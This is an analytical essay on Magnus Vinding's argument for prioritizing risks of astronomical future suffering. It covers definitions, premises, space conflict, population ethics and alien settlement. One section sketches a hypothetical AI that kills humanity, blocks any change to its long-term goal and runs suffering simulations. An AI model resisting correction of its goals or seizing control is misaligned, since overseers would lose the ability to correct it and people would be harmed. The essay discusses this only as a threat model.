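# Magnus Vinding's case for prioritizing s-risks, the risks of astronomical future suffering

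## What is an s-risk, and what exactly does Vinding claim?

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than Earth could contain. Magnus Vinding argues that reducing such risks should be a leading aim for anyone who wants to improve the long-term future. He and Tobias Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a research center, according to Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*. The center is concerned with severe suffering in all sentient beings, meaning all those that can feel, whether humans, other animals or possible future digital minds.

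Vinding makes his main case in chapter 14 of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). The first part of that book defends giving suffering moral priority, and the second part discusses how to reduce it in practice. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page lists three later books: *Reasoned Politics* (2022), *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2022) and *Compassionate Purpose* (2026). According to the center's *Publications* page, *Reasoned Politics* investigates which policies best alleviate severe suffering, and the essay collection contains 34 essays. Vinding also wrote essays for the center's website between 2020 and 2022. Most reply to philosophers who reject a moral focus on suffering, but a few deal with s-risks directly.

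### Defining an s-risk

The essayist Brian Tomasik, now an adviser to CRS, more or less coined the term in 2013. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor then defined it in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). In their earlier wording, an s-risk was an event that would cause astronomical suffering, far more than has occurred on Earth to date. Their latest version, edited in August 2019, instead defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means "significant relative to expected future suffering". The comparison includes only suffering that people can still influence.

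"Expected" is a technical term here. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a future with 1,000 units of suffering and a 99 percent chance of a future with 10 units. The expected suffering is 10 + 9.9, or 19.9 units, and about half of it comes from the future with a 1 percent chance. Much of the argument for prioritizing s-risks similarly relies on the fact that an unlikely future can account for a large share of expected suffering if it would contain enough suffering.

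In chapter 14, Vinding describes an s-risk as the risk that space colonization will create orders of magnitude more suffering than Earth could ever hold. His benchmark is Earth's capacity for suffering, rather than history or the expected future. Drawing on population estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he says that more than ten million times as much suffering could exist beyond Earth as could exist on Earth in the future.

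Whether a catastrophe counts as an s-risk can depend on what its scale is compared with. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, points out that even a civilization that never leaves Earth could include vast numbers of sentient beings. Under Vinding's definition, a catastrophe among those beings would be too small to qualify, however far it exceeded anything in history. The more recent definition in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* again uses history as the comparison, so it would include the same catastrophe.

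### How s-risks differ from extinction risks and existential risks

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out, whatever happens afterwards. Existential risk is broader. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers any outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, from January 2026, uses nearly the same definition. Bostrom argued that for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk, minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

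The three categories overlap without coinciding, as some examples show:

| Future | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Astronomical suffering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out and no vast suffering follows | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI system ends humanity, then causes vast suffering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity survives but stagnates on Earth forever | No | Yes | No |
| Humanity settles space and most beings there live in misery | No | Yes | Yes |
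| Space holds 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones | No | No | Yes |

The last row is an example from Althaus and Gloor. In it, there are ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one, so civilization has not lost its potential. But 10^25 unhappy beings are more than a million billion times the number of people now alive. Althaus and Gloor therefore classify an event that creates them as an s-risk but not an existential risk, except perhaps in the weak sense that the future would have been better if those beings had been happy too.

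The AI case comes from a footnote in chapter 14, where Vinding observes that AI systems could cause human extinction and then astronomical suffering. This matters because people often assume that nothing important happens after extinction. Someone who counts only human survival would not distinguish an AI that kills everyone and leaves the galaxy empty from one that kills everyone and fills the galaxy with suffering minds. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) similarly objects that participants in the debate over AI risk tend to sort the future into "doom", where humans lose control of AI and die out, and "non-doom", where they keep control. He considers this division inaccurate even as a first approximation, because human control does not make the risk of worst-case outcomes negligible.

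Even people who work on s-risks use the term differently. Max Daniel's 2017 talk, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk as *S-risks*, describes them in its subtitle as "the worst existential risks". That description fits the fourth row of the table but not the fifth.

### The dispute over the definition

The fifth row is also where the definition has drawn the most criticism. A critic within effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, compared two intergalactic civilizations. In one, a near-utopia, one person in 100 billion gets a headache each year. In the other, everyone is constantly tortured. With enough inhabitants, both contain vastly more suffering than Earth's whole history, so both count as s-risks on the earlier definition, even though most people would call the first future wonderful.

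The critic contrasted this with existential risk, which Bostrom defined in proportion to what could be lost. A civilization that could have settled 10^20 star systems and settles one fewer has lost more than humanity has ever had, but nobody would call that an existential catastrophe. A defender replied that the concept of existential risk is just as coarse, since it groups extinction with a permanent dystopia, although a person who cares mainly about suffering sees an enormous difference between them. That is a fair point about existential risk, but it doesn't answer the objection to the definition of s-risk. As the critic noted, even someone who cared only about suffering would ignore the headaches and work on the torture if the torture had some real chance of happening.

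Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, raises a similar objection to Baumann's 2022 book on s-risks, *Avoiding the Worst*. In his example, everyone in a vast cosmic population has an amazing life, apart from a very mild unpleasant sensation that lasts some minutes. This future is a very serious s-risk under Baumann's definition, which is based on total suffering. Rozas considers counting average well-being instead, or counting only lives that are bad on the whole, but concedes that each option has unpalatable implications. He also finds the definition too narrow, because the rise of industrial animal farming does not qualify as a realized s-risk. Rozas would prefer to speak of scenarios that may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering".

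The relative wording of 2019 excludes the headache case, provided that much worse futures are likely enough to raise the expected total of suffering. But whether something counts as an s-risk then depends on one's forecast, and the more pessimistic the forecast, the fewer events qualify. Even the suffering of the 10^25 unhappy beings qualifies only if it is a sizable part of the total one already expected.

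Vinding's definition of suffering gives him a different kind of partial answer. In chapter 1 he defines suffering as an overall bad state of feeling at a given moment. An ache or twinge during an experience that is agreeable overall doesn't meet this definition, so Rozas's mild sensation may not count. A headache bad enough to spoil the moment still would. In chapter 14 he also argues that every value system has reason to avoid "hell scenarios", in which suffering dominates on any measure. His appeal to broad agreement is best supported by these scenarios. People disagree about a future like the one in the fifth row, and Vinding calls the question of whether its happiness could justify its suffering the astronomical atrocity problem.

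### Suffering-focused ethics, and two claims of different strength

"Suffering-focused ethics" covers moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. In a joint introduction, Knutsson and Vinding stress that these views vary widely and that no sharp line separates them from other moral views. Strong negative utilitarianism, at one end, holds that only minimizing suffering matters. Weaker versions give happiness some value, but usually less weight than suffering. Other views combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect people's lives and autonomy, or with virtues such as compassion. In 1979, the philosopher Ohlsson proposed a categorical rule that we must never benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if this means that someone else dies, is degraded or suffers unbearably. Some people apply the priority on reducing suffering only to politics and allow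 more freedom in private life.

People can also arrive at such a view indirectly. Many believe there is a strong reason not to create a miserable life but no comparable reason to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the Asymmetry in population ethics. Someone who accepts it will worry much more about misery in the long-term future than about happy people who never come to exist.

Vinding defends two claims. His core claim is that reducing suffering deserves "a foremost priority" in practice, which includes putting it ahead of making untroubled people happier. His stronger claim is that we should minimize extreme suffering in particular. He holds that extreme suffering matters incomparably more, morally, than mild suffering, and that no amount of happiness for others can make up for it. He notes in a footnote that the stronger claim implies the core claim, but not vice versa.

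The distinction matters for s-risks. If the 10^25 unhappy beings are in extreme suffering, the stronger claim implies that no number of happy beings could make up for their suffering. Someone who accepts only the core claim still has to decide how much weight to give the 10^35 happy lives. Knutsson and Vinding also find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, but they say that this idea is controversial and that their views do not depend on it.

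### The case in five premises

Vinding does not set out his argument in numbered form, but it comes apart into five premises:

1. Future beings count. Their suffering is as much worth preventing as the suffering of beings alive today.
2. Reducing suffering has priority over creating happiness.
3. The probability of astronomical suffering is not negligible.
4. People can do something now to reduce that probability, or to make the outcome less bad.
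5. Few people are trying, so further effort is likely to achieve a lot.

He concludes that reducing s-risks should be a leading aim.

Vinding supports the first premise with Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could sustain at least 10^34 years of biological human life, and 10^60 if minds can run on other hardware. He has since considered what would follow if nobody could tell whether an action makes the long-term future better or worse. He says in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, and in the essay before it, that he remains skeptical of such complete cluelessness. But he argues that a person who accepts it can still give some weight, 5 percent in his example, to a view that counts only consequences people can realistically assess. In one of his toy models, 99 percent of the value we can influence then falls within the next 700 years.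 In another, which allows for expansion into space, virtually all of it falls within 10,000 years. A person who relied on this fallback would still have a reason to reduce suffering, but the stakes would lose much of their astronomical scale.

In the third premise, Vinding does not claim that astronomical suffering is the most likely outcome, or close to it. Rozas reports that Baumann puts the probability of an s-risk at no less than one in a thousand. As an illustration, multiplying one in a thousand by Vinding's factor of ten million gives expected suffering ten thousand times the most that Earth could hold. Rozas also mentions the standard worry that a big enough catastrophe will dominate such calculations however tiny its probability.

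On the fourth premise, Vinding claims that it should be easier to steer away from broad classes of terrible futures than to hit the narrow target of a utopia. On the fifth, Althaus and Gloor wrote about the neglect of s-risks and could name only one organization focused mainly on them, their own publisher, the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Baumann divides the case differently, into longtermism, a suffering focus and a worst-case focus. Longtermism is the view that what matters most about our actions is how they affect the very long-run future, so it covers Vinding's first premise and part of his fourth. The suffering focus matches his second premise, though Baumann observes that someone who values happiness and suffering equally may also reach it on empirical grounds, by concluding that preventing large-scale harm is the most effective way to do good.

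Baumann usefully adds a worst-case focus. He imagines three futures: one with no severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with astronomical suffering. A worst-case focus is the belief that the gap between the second and third is so much larger than the gap between the first and second that preventing the third matters most, even after allowing for its lower probability. Vinding relies on the same idea when he writes that scenarios with astronomical suffering deserve far more attention than those with little, even if they are less likely. But a person could accept all of Vinding's first three premises and still think that most preventable suffering lies in middling futures. Baumann finds all three of his own premises "plausible, but not unassailable" and accepts them in moderate form. He considers further work on s-risks valuable, though not orders of magnitude more valuable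 than other work.

### How strong is the conclusion?

Vinding states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. At the start of chapter 14, he writes that reducing s-risks "should be a priority on all views concerned about future suffering". Later in the chapter, he calls it "a plausible priority on many different value systems", and in 2024 he called it important according to virtually all impartial value systems. These are claims that s-risk reduction is *a* priority, not necessarily the top one. Even so, his argument doesn't fully support the first claim. Everyone who cares about future suffering has a reason to want s-risks reduced, but a utilitarian who weighs happiness and suffering equally can agree with that and still think that the next dollar would do more good if spent on preventing extinction.

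Vinding goes further in the chapter's last lines. He considers whether building up research, cooperation and concern for suffering is the main mission that people should now pursue "to prevent the greatest amount of horrors we can", and answers, "I suspect it is." He tentatively ranks this mission first, but only as a way to prevent horrors. A reader with other goals would need the second premise to reach the same conclusion.

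He is less explicit about extinction. Althaus and Gloor say that from a suffering-focused perspective, s-risks should come before extinction risks. Vinding gives no such ranking in chapter 14, where he compares reducing s-risks with creating a utopia, but his premises imply it. He argues that space colonization would probably be very bad from the perspective of someone who puts suffering first, so that person's first aim cannot be to ensure that humanity survives to colonize space. He comes closest to ranking the two in *Thoughts on AI pause*. Advocates of a pause mostly want to keep humanity from losing control of AI. Vinding does not oppose them, but he thinks a pause is unlikely to be among the best ways to reduce future suffering. He considers it more promising to work on preventing the worst failures of AI and to persuade people to give s-risks more priority.

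## How could space colonization, conflict and AI cause astronomical suffering?

Vinding's third premise is that the probability of astronomical suffering is not negligible. In chapter 14, he reduces the requirements for such suffering to two conditions: large-scale space colonization, and too little concern for suffering among those who carry it out. He doubts that anyone can dismiss this combination as extremely improbable, since serious projects to colonize Mars already exist and humanity shows little concern for most of the beings that suffer today.

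A settlement on Mars would be far too small to cause astronomical suffering, though. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that building a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a hundred years. Even then, a million people cannot suffer more than the billions on Earth. To exceed Earth's capacity for suffering by orders of magnitude, civilization would have to reach other stars or fill the solar system with far more minds than Earth can hold. Vinding expects civilization to spread through the solar system within a few centuries if technology keeps advancing at its recent pace. Expansion beyond the solar system is more speculative.

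### Why Vinding thinks the probability is not negligible

Vinding's first reason is that only two conditions have to hold, but these are not quite enough. Colonizers who didn't care about suffering would still cause little of it if their economy ran on machines that feel nothing. Someone must also find suffering useful, want it, or want something else that causes it as a side effect.

He also argues that s-risks are disjunctive, meaning that many unrelated developments could each produce one. For example, the Center for Reducing Suffering notes that if digital minds proved impossible, that would not directly reduce the risk from industrialized animal exploitation. If there were ten independent routes to astronomical suffering, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. On Vinding's definition, however, every route requires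 large-scale colonization. If colonization has a 10 percent chance, and each of the ten routes has a 1 percent chance once it has happened, the total falls to just under 1 percent, which is still not negligible but is a tenth of the earlier figure.

His remaining reason is that people have repeatedly caused suffering on a large scale relative to their resources, through genocide and factory farming. According to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and were killing about 70 billion a year by 2020. Vinding suggests that some kind of factory farming could extend into space.

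This example is doubtful if taken literally, because animals need feed, water and room, which are all expensive away from Earth. Gottlieb also suggests that colonization might encourage humane technologies such as meat grown from cells. It is harder to dismiss the concern that future producers could treat other kinds of beings as producers treat animals now, keeping them in misery because it is cheap, without any wish to hurt them.

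### The ten-million figure and the problem of small probabilities

Vinding thinks that space could hold more than ten million times as much suffering as Earth, so even a small chance of suffering on that scale means a great deal of expected suffering. With a hypothetical 1 in 100,000 chance of all of it occurring, the expected amount would be more than 100 times the most that Earth could hold.

The multiplier is cautious if one accepts Bostrom's population estimates. If Earth's population stayed at ten billion for the next billion years, roughly as long as the planet stays habitable, people would live a total of 10^19 years. Bostrom's lower estimate of 10^34 years is a million billion times as many. Vinding's multiplier is far enough below this ratio to allow for the animals that also live on Earth.

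But the figure describes how much suffering is possible, and an actual catastrophe might involve far less. A catastrophe with only a hundred-thousandth of that suffering would still involve 100 times Earth's maximum, enough to count as an s-risk, though at the same odds of 1 in 100,000 it would add only a thousandth of Earth's maximum to the expected total. The calculation therefore depends on how likely the largest catastrophes are, whereas Vinding's three reasons mostly concern whether any s-risk will occur.

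Another worry, which Rozas mentions, is that enormous stakes will dominate such calculations however tiny the probability. Philosophers illustrate this with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However little you trust the stranger, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value if the promised reward is big enough, yet almost everyone thinks you should refuse. One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, although the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that any particular threshold seems somewhat arbitrary.

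Vinding agrees that s-risks would not merit priority if their probability were negligibly low, but replies that it is not. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, lends this reply some support. People routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to prevent them, so Lewis thinks that risks at least that likely should not raise Pascalian worries. The illustrative probability of 1 in 100,000 is ten times higher.

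That helps only if the estimate is reliable. Insurers can estimate the odds of many rare accidents from past cases, but nobody has records of past space civilizations, so a guess about them could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. A cautious person might reasonably act on a well-supported probability of one in a million while giving little weight to an invented probability of one in a thousand. Vinding offers no number. A donor also needs to know the probability that the donation will prevent a catastrophe, which is far lower than the probability of the catastrophe itself.

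### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, classifies s-risks by how the suffering arises. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of pursuing some other goal, as it is on a smaller scale in factory farming. Future developers might find that artificial minds learn faster with something like pain, or entertainment companies might fill violent simulations with characters that can feel.

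An agential s-risk arises when someone wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Baumann's example is wild animal suffering on many planets. He considers this category less worrying because there is no evidence that such suffering is common in the universe. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, he would call the resulting suffering an incidental s-risk.

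Vinding's second condition, too little concern for suffering, fits the incidental cases best, since an agent bent on revenge may be intensely interested in suffering and want more of it. Indifferent people can often be persuaded to accept an alternative that involves less suffering. Someone who wants forests on other planets might happily accept forests in which the animals do not suffer, but someone who thinks the enemy deserves torment has no reason to accept a painless substitute.

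Some researchers therefore expect deliberate cruelty to become relatively more important as technology gives people greater control over outcomes. Critics answer that wild animals already suffer far more than the victims of any ideological atrocity. Both sides could be right, since the critics are describing the present. But the prediction assumes that future people will choose to remove suffering once that becomes easy, and factory farming is a reason to doubt this. Baumann warns that his examples together may cover only a small fraction of s-risks, because the most important ones may be things nobody has thought of.

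### Conflict between space settlements

For the conflict route, Vinding relies on the political scientist Daniel Deudney and on Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres. In a 2018 article for the magazine Nautilus, Torres lays out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Settlers spread to planets and artificial habitats with very different environments. Natural selection and, more importantly, technological changes to their bodies and brains turn them into separate species. Their cultures and ideologies diverge too.
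2. These species struggle to understand or trust one another. One may even doubt that another is conscious, and so feel no duty to spare it pain.
3. Each arms itself for protection. Its neighbors cannot tell whether the weapons are for defense or attack, so they arm as well. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.
4. No common government can keep the peace, because messages and police take too long to arrive. A signal needs about 20 years to reach Gliese 581 d, which is close by the standards of planets outside the solar system.
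5. Deterrence fails as well. With so many civilizations about, the victim of an attack may not know whom to strike back at, and new weapons may outpace any defense. Even a peaceful species may then decide that it is safer to attack first.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney is concerned largely with the solar system, which he thinks would come to resemble "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs" (quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*). The dangers Gottlieb lists from the book include new opportunities for war, totalitarian rule, and the use of asteroid-deflection technology to steer asteroids towards Earth. Gottlieb replies that a network of bases across the solar system would also be better at stopping natural asteroids, so the overall risk of a strike might not rise. But he concedes that war between diverging populations may be a real problem.

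In a reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković (2018) argues that human aggression is a product of natural selection, and that beings who have left biological evolution behind may well lack it. He also thinks that interstellar war makes little military sense. Attackers would face huge delays and supply problems, while defenders could prepare, concentrate their forces and destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources without a fight. On weapons that could destroy a galaxy, he calculates that merely scattering the Milky Way's stars would take at least ten million years and the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns.

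The philosopher John Danaher reaches a similar view in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), arguing that isolated colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about. He adds that Torres's premises show only that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely.

These replies seriously weaken the argument that colonies around distant stars would fight wars of conquest. They are a weaker answer to Deudney's worry about the solar system, where rivals would be close enough to reach one another. Ćirković is also too optimistic about government over long distances. He compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, but Gottlieb reports a historical analysis of the Roman, Mongol, British and Russian empires that puts the practical limit at about three months for a one-way message. By that standard, one government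 could rule Earth and Mars but not a planet orbiting even the nearest other star, which a message would take at least 4.2 years to reach.

Ćirković's strongest point may even be a reason to worry more about s-risks. Baumann argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* that strong defenses could be more dangerous than strong offensive weapons. If nobody can invade a distant settlement, civilizations may stay at peace, but nobody can stop the settlement's rulers from torturing the beings inside it.

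Torres's article is mostly about annihilation rather than suffering, and a war that quickly killed everyone would also end suffering. Conflict leads to an s-risk only if the fighting or cruelty lasts, or if one side deliberately creates suffering to make the other give in.

Vinding writes in his introduction that a very bad future "may in fact be a likely outcome", but in chapter 14 he says it is by no means certain that Deudney and Torres are right. He claims only that their analyses "merit closer study". His three reasons for taking s-risks seriously do not depend on those analyses.

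### AI as a cause of s-risks

Vinding's main AI scenario, given in a footnote, is that an AI system drives humanity extinct and goes on to cause suffering. DiGiovanni explains how that might work. An AI with a long-term goal has reason to stop anyone, including its own successors, from changing that goal. If it also gained enough power to prevent interference, its goals could shape the future for a very long time. Such an AI could cause suffering without being cruel. In Baumann's example, it might run huge numbers of simulated minds to study human psychology or predict its rivals' actions, and those minds might suffer.

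This scenario requires the AI to win control, which is less likely if AI progresses gradually, as Vinding expects. It also requires that simulated minds can suffer, a claim DiGiovanni describes as philosophically controversial. He also considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction.

Keeping AI under human control would not remove the danger, because a system that obeys its owner will also obey a cruel one. Researchers studying ideological fanaticism recently asked 1,084 people in several countries whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long such people should suffer, and thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25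 percent did. Answering a survey takes no commitment, and few of these people would probably build such a place if they could. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that everyone would use great power to reduce suffering.

In Vinding's other AI scenario, expansion into space makes states or settlements afraid of each other, and they may race to build more powerful AI. Competitors in a race have an incentive to skimp on safety. The scenario is weakest on timing, because Gottlieb expects superintelligent AI, if anyone develops it, to arrive before or alongside large-scale colonization. Fear between space settlements would then come too late to start the race, although rivalry on Earth could still start one.

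### Risk factors

Because any specific scenario is so speculative, Baumann also looks for risk factors, conditions that would make many different s-risks more likely or more severe. He names four:

- technology advanced enough to create astronomical suffering, including the means to colonize space
- a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, whether from ignorance, indifference or competitive pressure
- security and law enforcement too weak to stop those who want to cause harm
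- polarization between groups whose values have little in common

He guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because strengths in one area can make up for weaknesses in another. For instance, if few people care about suffering but political institutions broker fair compromises, those few might still secure protections that require little sacrifice from others for beings that would otherwise suffer.

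This reasoning is in tension with Vinding's point that there are many routes to an s-risk. If the worst outcomes require several safeguards to fail at once, they are less likely than a list of separate routes suggests. But the failures may have a common cause. An arms race discourages precautions and can escalate into open conflict, so a single bitter rivalry could cause several safeguards to fail together.

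## Why put preventing astronomical suffering before preventing extinction?

For someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, most of the loss from extinction is the happiness of people who do not exist yet. So the comparison between s-risks and extinction risks depends heavily on Vinding's second premise, that reducing suffering has priority over creating happiness. He tests this premise by considering a future that many people would call a success.

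### The astronomical atrocity problem

Suppose humanity settles space and creates a population of 10^32, of whom 99.999999 percent are extremely happy and the other 10^24 live in extreme suffering. Vinding's astronomical atrocity problem is whether the happy lives can justify the miserable ones. He considers these proportions far better than anyone should realistically expect, yet the victims would still outnumber everyone now alive by more than 100 trillion to one.

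A utilitarian who simply adds up welfare will answer yes, unless one miserable life is bad enough to cancel a hundred million happy ones. Vinding warns against reaching this answer by extrapolating from everyday cases, such as a pleasant evening that makes up for a headache. He lists six considerations that this extrapolation ignores:

1. A headache that does not spoil the evening is not suffering on his definition.
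2. Mild suffering may not be comparable to extreme suffering, which he describes as so unbearable that nobody can consent to it.
3. The person with the headache also enjoys the evening. Many philosophers deny that one person's happiness can justify another person's suffering.
4. If the Asymmetry in population ethics is correct, creating the happy lives was not important in the first place.
5. Happiness may have diminishing returns, so that each extra happy life adds less value than the one before, while each extra miserable life is just as bad as the last.
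6. Beyond some threshold of intensity and duration, perhaps no amount of good can outweigh suffering. If someone puts the threshold at the lifelong intense suffering of 10^20 beings, Vinding's imagined future exceeds it ten thousand times over.

The hardest of these arguments to dismiss is the one that distinguishes trade-offs within one life from trade-offs between people. In one of Vinding's examples, Bob could have an hour of the greatest possible happiness if Alice suffered for an hour, with her suffering slightly less intense than his happiness. Otherwise both would feel neutral. Vinding expects most people to deny that morality requires the trade.

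A utilitarian can answer that we can infer little from a one-for-one trade about a trade of one against a hundred million. But if large enough numbers can justify a trade, they can also justify less attractive ones. In *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, Vinding raises the Very Repugnant Conclusion, roughly that enough lives barely worth living can compensate for any number of hellish ones. He points out that the philosopher William MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to MacAskill's own favored view.

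### How quickly would the value of happiness have to diminish?

Vinding suggests that "weakly diminishing returns" to happiness could be enough to give preventing suffering supreme priority on an astronomical scale, even for someone who would not give it that priority on Earth. He does not work this out with numbers, but a simple example of our own can test it. Let n happy lives be worth n^a, where a is between 0 and 1, let each miserable life count as −1, and let there be one miserable life for every 10^8 happy ones. The total value is then

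n^a − n/10^8.

With a = 0.5, a civilization of 10^10 happy people has a value of 100,000 − 100, which is clearly positive. One with 10^32 happy people has a value of 10^16 − 10^24, which is overwhelmingly negative. So far the example supports Vinding, since the two civilizations have the same proportions and differ only in size.

But a = 0.5 is a steep decline, because a hundred times as many happy people are worth only ten times as much. For a population of 10^32, the total turns negative only if a is below 0.75. With a = 0.9, the happy lives would still outweigh the miserable ones by about 63,000 to one, and the population would have to reach 10^80 before the total turned negative. Giving each miserable life a weight of −1,000 raises the cutoff only from 0.75 to about 0.84. Weakly diminishing returns may therefore not be enough to support Vinding's conclusion. The conclusion is safer if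 the value of happiness has an upper limit, because some finite amount of suffering would then outweigh any amount of happiness.

The example also shows why some people reject diminishing returns altogether. It seems strange that a civilization could be good while a larger one with the same proportions of happiness and suffering is terrible. The philosopher Derek Parfit insisted that extra suffering never becomes less bad, and found it more plausible that extra happiness becomes less valuable. Vinding acknowledges in a later essay that Parfit eventually rejected the claim about happiness because of its implications.

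### Do most people share this asymmetry?

That essay, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, draws on a 2022 study by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues. They asked Americans to compare civilizations that would last for millions of years and differ only in size. The pairs were 1,000 people versus 10,000, 1 million versus 10 million, and 1 billion versus 10 billion.

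When everyone was happy, participants generally preferred 10,000 people to 1,000. This preference weakened as the numbers grew, and on average participants preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. Their median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million people. When everyone was unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilization, and did so more strongly as the numbers grew.

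An ideal of 1.5 million people is about one five-thousandth of the present world population, which suggests that some participants were thinking of crowding. The researchers had told them that overpopulation and resource depletion would not be a problem, but Vinding concedes that these worries may still have influenced them. The study is evidence against a popular mandate to fill the galaxy with happy people. It provides little evidence about how people view extinction, because someone who thinks that 1.5 million happy people would be ideal still wants those people to exist.

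In a pilot study, Caviola and colleagues asked 172 people how many happy people there would have to be for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. The average answer was about 100. Vinding calls this a rather strong asymmetry, but if it is treated as a fixed ratio, it counts against his view. The future he finds troubling has a hundred million happy people for each miserable one, which is a million times the ratio the participants required, so they should be willing to create it.

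He replies in a footnote that the questions involved populations of only 10 to 1,000, and that people might demand a higher ratio for larger ones. That would fit the other results, but he has no data on it, and the ratio would have to rise more than a millionfold. The pilot also asked about unhappy people in general, while the victims in Vinding's argument are in extreme suffering. In a survey he cites, about 45 percent of 99 respondents said no number of additional happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering.

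### Has evolution skewed our intuitions?

Even if many people share these intuitions, they could be mistaken. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding responds to one argument that they are. According to this argument, evolution has probably made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal loses all its future chances to reproduce from a fatal injury but gains much less from a single act of mating. But engineers might design future minds whose joy is as intense as the worst agony, and people who knew both extremes might then judge them equally important.

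Vinding mainly replies that equal intensity would not make happiness and suffering equally important, because a being in agony urgently needs help, while nobody is worse off for lacking a joy that nobody needs. He adds that most of us have not experienced the worst suffering either, so our inexperience could lead us to underestimate suffering as well as happiness. Engineers also might not remove the imbalance, since future competition might still favor minds motivated by intense suffering.

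Vinding's main reply works for people who already give suffering priority over equally intense happiness. He also wants the support of utilitarians who focus on suffering only because it can be more intense than happiness. The reply doesn't work for them, because they would lose their reason for that focus if technology made equally intense happiness possible.

He also argues that we may be biased in the opposite direction. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger believes that humans have an "existence bias", a drive to prolong their lives almost no matter what, and Vinding thinks this may make us too willing to believe that happiness outweighs suffering. This argument is more speculative, because a strong wish to stay alive does not obviously lead anyone to think that one stranger's happiness can justify another's torment.

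### Who would settle space if humanity died out?

If Vinding is right about the atrocity problem, the simplest argument for putting s-risks first is that reducing extinction risk makes a future more likely but often does not robustly improve its quality, as the Center on Long-Term Risk puts it. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, likewise recommends making an intergalactic future more humane if it happens, instead of making sure it happens.

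This argument is incomplete if other civilizations would settle space in our absence. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*, Vinding imagines N civilizations that together cause an amount of suffering S. If we know nothing special about humanity, we can estimate that it would cause the average amount, S/N. But humanity could be far from average, just as some people prevent far more animal suffering than they cause, even though the average person adds to it by eating meat. Humanity might cause astronomical suffering or prevent aliens from causing it, and these possibilities are the two "tails" of the title. Vinding thinks the harmful tail is probably somewhat larger.

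The size of the beneficial tail depends on whether other civilizations will also settle space. Vinding quotes estimates by the researcher Lukas Finnveden that rely on the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that favors theories on which more observers like us exist. By these estimates, other civilizations will on average already have taken 95 percent of the space within reach when settlers from Earth arrive. Without us, others would eventually take about 70 percent of the remainder, and 30 percent would stay empty. Human survival would therefore add settlers to only 1.5 percent of reachable space, and in another 3.5 percent settlers from Earth would take the place of others.

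Suppose, in another rough calculation of our own, that aliens cause an amount A of suffering in each percent of space they settle, and humans cause H. If humanity survives, it adds 5H and prevents 3.5A. Survival then reduces total suffering only if H is less than 0.7A, so humans would have to cause over 30 percent less suffering than aliens would in the same amount of space. Nobody knows whether they would, but reducing H helps whatever the value of A.

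Vinding argues that preventing extinction is good if humanity turns out to be better than rival civilizations, but could be bad if it turns out to be typical or worse. Better values and more cooperation would be good in both cases. If civilizations would fill nearly the same amount of space with or without us, he thinks even a classical utilitarian should consider it safest to improve our civilization before pushing for it to expand.

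One researcher later extended this reasoning, calculating that other civilizations would take at least 84 percent of the resources that humanity would otherwise have used, and guessing that they would create 95 to 99 percent as much value from each unit. Even on a more cautious assumption of 90 percent, the long-term value of preventing extinction falls by about three quarters for a classical utilitarian. If civilizations differ equally little in the suffering they cause, any advantage humanity has would be well below the level at which its survival would reduce suffering.

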